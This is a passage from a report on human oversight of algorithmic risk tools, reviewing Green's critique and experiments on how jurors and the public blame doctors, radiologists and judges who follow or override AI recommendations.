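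The documents take three approaches. The least demanding restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, the next stress that staff keep their discretion, and the strictest require human input to be "meaningful". Green finds two flaws in all of them:

1. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask, such as spotting a tool's errors and correcting for its biases.
2. The promise of oversight therefore makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools. It gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility for harm onto junior staff.

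The second flaw does not necessarily follow from the first. Human oversight legitimises a bad tool only if the government would otherwise have rejected or fixed it. That is plausible for ICE, which could alter its software while pointing out that officers still decided each case. It is harder to show for Kentucky, which had scored defendants since 1976 and whose legislature openly voted for the change in 2011.

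### The experiments with Chen

Part of Green's evidence comes from experiments he ran with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they recruited people online, showed them profiles of criminal defendants and asked them to predict who would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. People who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. They were also poor at judging their own accuracy and the score's. Seeing the score raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones.

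In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen asked 2,140 people to make predictions and decisions about either pretrial release or government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk score made people's predictions more accurate but also changed how much weight they gave to risk when deciding. A score can therefore improve someone's predictions while moving their decisions further from other aims, such as protecting a defendant's liberty or meeting a family's need for a decent home.

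The participants were untrained members of the public with no caseload, and their decisions affected no real defendant. They saw only a short written profile, so they had almost no private information. The first experiment is therefore a harsh test of discretion. But the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city were professionals with more information, and 90% of them did worse than their tool, so the participants' inexperience cannot be the whole explanation.

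### Replies to Green

Human oversight can be worth having even if it is unreliable. Allegheny's hotline workers missed many of their tool's mistakes, but they caught enough to protect some children from a fault that the software alone would not have caught. A tool with a fallible reviewer should be compared with the same tool without one. The evidence on that comparison is mixed, and the result depends heavily on whether workers can see the original records and have time to read them.

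The Colorado trial is a more serious challenge, because children suffered less harm when teams could see the scores, even though the teams did not follow them closely. Green could fairly answer that the trial supports his remedy. Its researchers tested how people used the tool before claiming that it worked, which few of the agencies in this report did.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue instead, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), that people in these systems do many jobs besides correcting errors, such as treating someone with dignity, slowing a process down or being answerable for the result, and that lawmakers should specify which job they want done. A counsellor who listens to a jobseeker for 20 minutes may be valuable even if she never improves on the score. This answers part of Green's first objection but makes the second more pressing, because an agency that wants somebody to be answerable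 can choose an employee with no power over the tool.

### Approval before use

Green proposes *institutional oversight* in two stages, rather than dropping human oversight or banning algorithms altogether. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any human oversight it plans will work and that the tool improves people's decisions. It would then publish the justification, and could not use the tool until the public had reviewed it and the proper body had approved it.

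This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that has the data. NaviHealth's staff targets and ICE's removal of the release option would both have been easier to challenge if someone had had to defend them in advance. Green's proposal covers only government, though, so lawmakers would have to extend it to cover private insurers or lenders.

The best evidence about a tool comes from real use, so it is hard to get before the tool is approved. Finding out that Colorado's scores reduced injuries required letting some teams see the scores. A workable version of Green's rule would have to permit small trials before approval. It would also have to require new evidence after approval, since judges in Kentucky and Virginia changed how they used their tools over time.

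Public review can also fail. In Pennsylvania, the sentencing commission made concessions to its critics that left judges with a tool they ignored. A rule like Green's would have been more useful there if it had required the commission either to show that judges would act on the tool's prompts or to abandon the tool.

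## Experiments on blame for rejecting a prediction

Laws on human oversight assume that people with the authority to override a tool will sometimes do so. They may be reluctant if a failed override brings them more blame than following the tool would have. Researchers test for this difference in blame by giving participants a short invented case, called a *vignette*, in which a decision has ended badly, and asking how much the decision-maker was at fault.

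Two effects could lead people who override a tool to be blamed more than people who follow it. Following the tool may provide cover, reducing blame below what a person would get with no tool, or overriding it may bring a penalty, raising blame above that level. Albright's model of cover and McLaughlin and Spiess's model of a penalty predict the same decisions in Kentucky's bail records. An experiment can distinguish the two effects, provided some participants read a version with no tool.

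### A chemotherapy dose

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked US adults to judge a doctor who was treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI program recommended either the standard dose of a drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual one of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability. The researchers analysed 1,356 answers after dropping about a third, mostly from people who failed comprehension checks.

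*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The sample included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Software recommended | Doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
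|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose | Unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose | Unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

The effect of an override is clearer when comparing doctors who gave the same dose. Both teams concentrate instead on whether the doctor accepted or rejected a given piece of advice. A doctor who rejects the standard advice also gives five times the usual dose, so her low rating reflects both the override and the unusual dose. In the 2020 experiment, among doctors who gave the same dose, those who went against the software scored 1.22 points lower than those who followed it. The gap was the same for the standard and the unusual dose.

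By 2023, both gaps had shrunk to 0.42 points among US adults. Tacconelli and colleagues call their result a replication, and the pattern did replicate, but the effect was about two-thirds smaller. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or differences in the samples and question wording may explain some of the drop.

Tacconelli and colleagues also report that participants judged accepting and rejecting the unusual advice as equally reasonable. But they counted any gap below half a standard deviation, about 0.8 points, as equivalent. That threshold is larger than the 0.71-point gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice, which they treat as important. German physicians were more lenient than either public sample, but they also rated the doctor who accepted standard advice higher (6.03) than the one who rejected it (5.31).

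Neither experiment included a doctor who had no software, so neither can tell cover from a penalty.

### A missed finding on a scan

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues did include such a group in an experiment published in 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the experiment in detail. Participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or a cancer (682 participants), and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

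| What participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Software also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Software also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| Software found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Software found it, and half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The penalty for disagreeing with software that turned out to be right was large, about 15 points on average across the two cases. There was much less evidence that agreeing with software that was wrong protected against blame. When the software had also missed the problem, the share siding with the patient fell by an average of 4 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points if the groups were of equal size.

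For radiologists, then, the evidence seems to fit McLaughlin and Spiess's penalty for rejecting a recommendation better than Albright's cover for following one. But the jurors may have blamed radiologists for missing a visible bleed rather than for disagreeing with the software. If the software could find the bleed, perhaps a careful radiologist should have found it too.

In the brain bleed case, telling jurors how often the software raises false alarms removed all the added blame on the radiologist for rejecting its finding. In the cancer case, the two error rates lowered the share of jurors siding with the patient by only 6 and 7 points, and with roughly 136 people in each group, either drop could be chance. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that the error rates "clearly reduced" perceived liability, but the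 results support this only for the brain bleed.

The 1% figure also seems to have protected radiologists who agreed with the software, who had little protection without it. When the radiologist and the software both missed the bleed and jurors knew the software was reliable, the radiologist lost 34% of the time, compared with 56.3% for one who had no software. Whether following a tool protects someone may therefore depend on what the people judging them know about its record.

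*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment with the same kind of brain-bleed case. Participants acted as jurors, and in every version of the case the software flagged the bleed and the radiologist missed it. Of the 142 participants who read that the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the software's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. Of the 140 who read that the radiologist first interpreted the scan without the software and then looked again with it, 52.9% sided with the patient. Participants may have respected the radiologist's independent judgment, or they may have given credit for looking twice.

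Douglas County's child-protection teams form a judgment before they see the risk score, which might protect them from blame in a similar way. But they hardly ever changed their minds after seeing it, so a procedure that shields workers from blame can also make the tool less useful.

### Judges and officials

There are far fewer experiments on officials than on doctors, and there seem to be none on social workers. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the bail cases. The researchers asked 2,765 US adults how much they blamed a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian in another drunk-driving crash. In some versions, the judge decided alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both recommended probation or prison, and the judge followed or overrode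 the advice.

A judge who followed the algorithm got slightly more blame than one who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale. A judge who overrode it got about 6% more than one who decided alone, and the difference between the judge who followed it and the judge who overrode it could easily be chance. In a second study with 1,423 people, neither judge got significantly more blame than one who had no advice. The advice also made no difference to whether people said they would vote for the judge.

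These results fit poorly with Albright's theory that a recommendation protects elected judges from their voters. The theory could still hold if judges believe they are protected even when they aren't, or if they worry more about an opponent's advertisements than about the average voter. The recommendation in the vignette also came from software that computer scientists and criminal justice experts had designed, and such a recommendation may protect a judge less than Kentucky's statute does.

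Participants who trusted experts most blamed the judge who overrode the algorithm about a third more than did those who trusted experts least. Ozer and colleagues also found some evidence that people blamed the judge who followed the algorithm because they thought she had given up her own judgment. Radiologists may get less of this kind of blame, since reading a scan is a technical task, while the public elects or appoints judges to choose sentences.

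Studies elsewhere differ on whether using an algorithm reduces blame. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims deservingness* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) found that 1,098 Chinese citizens assigned less blame for official errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, a Dutch experiment with 2,483 people, participants held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as by a person. They held a public body more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside company had. If that holds more widely, an agency that builds its own tool, as Nebraska plans to, will find faults more easily but take more of the blame for them.

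### From a scan to a forecast

If a radiologist rejects software's finding of a bleed, later proof that the bleed was on the scan shows that she was wrong and the software was right. But misconduct after a judge overrides a risk score doesn't show that the judge misjudged the risk. A judge might release 100 people whom a tool recommended detaining, each with a 30% chance of misconduct, because she thinks 30% is too low to justify jail. About 30 of them will misbehave, even though she and the tool agreed about the risk. Anyone who sees only one of those 30 cases will think that she was wrong and the tool was right.

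An outcome proxy makes this worse, because the public may misunderstand what the score predicts. In Allegheny County, a high score predicts foster-care placement, not injury. If a worker screens out a high-scoring call and the child is later injured, people will probably say that the software had predicted the injury.

The finding about error rates could help here. In the Colorado trial county, even children with the top score had only a 48% chance of removal within two years, so the agency could truthfully say that more than half of them would stay at home. That is close to the false-alarm rate that protected the radiologist in the brain-bleed case. However, this defence would only be available to workers who overrode high scores, and nobody seems to have tested it on a jury in a case about a forecast.

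Experiments on forecasts are also limited to lenient mistakes. Ozer and colleagues could not write a version in which the judge needlessly jails someone, because nobody can know that the jailed person would have behaved if released.

### Moral crumple zones

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can also take the blame, even if she barely controls the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

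One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. They raised the nose when they needed to lower it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' errors. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, which gave them little practice at flying by hand.

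Another case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise her, and running the software had switched off the car's own automatic braking. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that he would not rule out charges against the safety driver.

Elish draws on a handful of accidents and the press coverage of them, so her paper cannot show how common the pattern is. The operators also made real mistakes, and how much blame they deserved is open to argument. She includes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could learn that something was wrong only from patients who felt pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had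 found the manufacturer at fault. Elish concludes that crumple zones tend to form straight after a well-publicised accident, and that it matters how far the operator seemed able to intervene.

Cover shifts blame from a judge who could have decided otherwise to the recommendation, whereas a crumple zone shifts it from the institution to a worker who had little real chance to decide otherwise. Cover seems most likely when the recommendation has authority of its own, as a statute does, and people believe that the tool is usually right. A crumple zone is more likely when a junior employee is formally allowed to override the tool but lacks the time, records or job security to do it. The institution can then use her right to override to argue that she should have known better.

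The same worker could be both blamed for following a score and protected by having followed it. Suppose the fault in Allegheny's database gives a family with a long history a low score, the worker screens out the call, and the child is badly hurt. She can say that the score was low, and the county can reply that she could have opened the records. In the first week, reporters will know who took the call but not that the software was broken. If an audit finds the fault a year later, she will have a stronger defense, but long after she was blamed.

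### What the vignettes leave out

No participant in these experiments had to make anyone pay damages or lose an election, and people's ratings may not match what they would do. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants held people who had followed selfish advice slightly less responsible when the adviser was a human than when it was an AI. But when participants could spend points to punish those people, they did not punish the ones with a human adviser any less.

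Real jurors also hear experts from both sides and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. Opinions may also be changing quickly. The penalty in the chemotherapy case shrank within three years, and Bernstein says in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that perceptions of AI are evolving with the technology.

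Every vignette about doctors starts with a patient who has already been harmed, but a doctor deciding whether to override the software also has to consider how likely harm is. Suppose she thinks the patient has a 20% chance of harm if she follows the software and a 10% chance if she overrides it. If jurors would find against her in 50% of harmful cases where she followed it and 73% where she overrode it, her chance of losing a lawsuit is 10% if she follows it and 7.3% if she overrides it. Overriding is then legally safer for her, even though jurors judge it more harshly when harm occurs, as long as her private information is as good as she thinks.

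The most serious omission from these experiments is the employer. A juror sees one override that ended in disaster, while a supervisor sees all of a worker's overrides and can penalise her for their number, even if every one was right. Former NaviHealth case managers describe this kind of pressure from their length-of-stay targets. No patient would sue a case manager for getting them an extra week of care. To learn what consequences she faces for an override, researchers would have to ask managers, rather than members of the public, to judge a month of her decisions.
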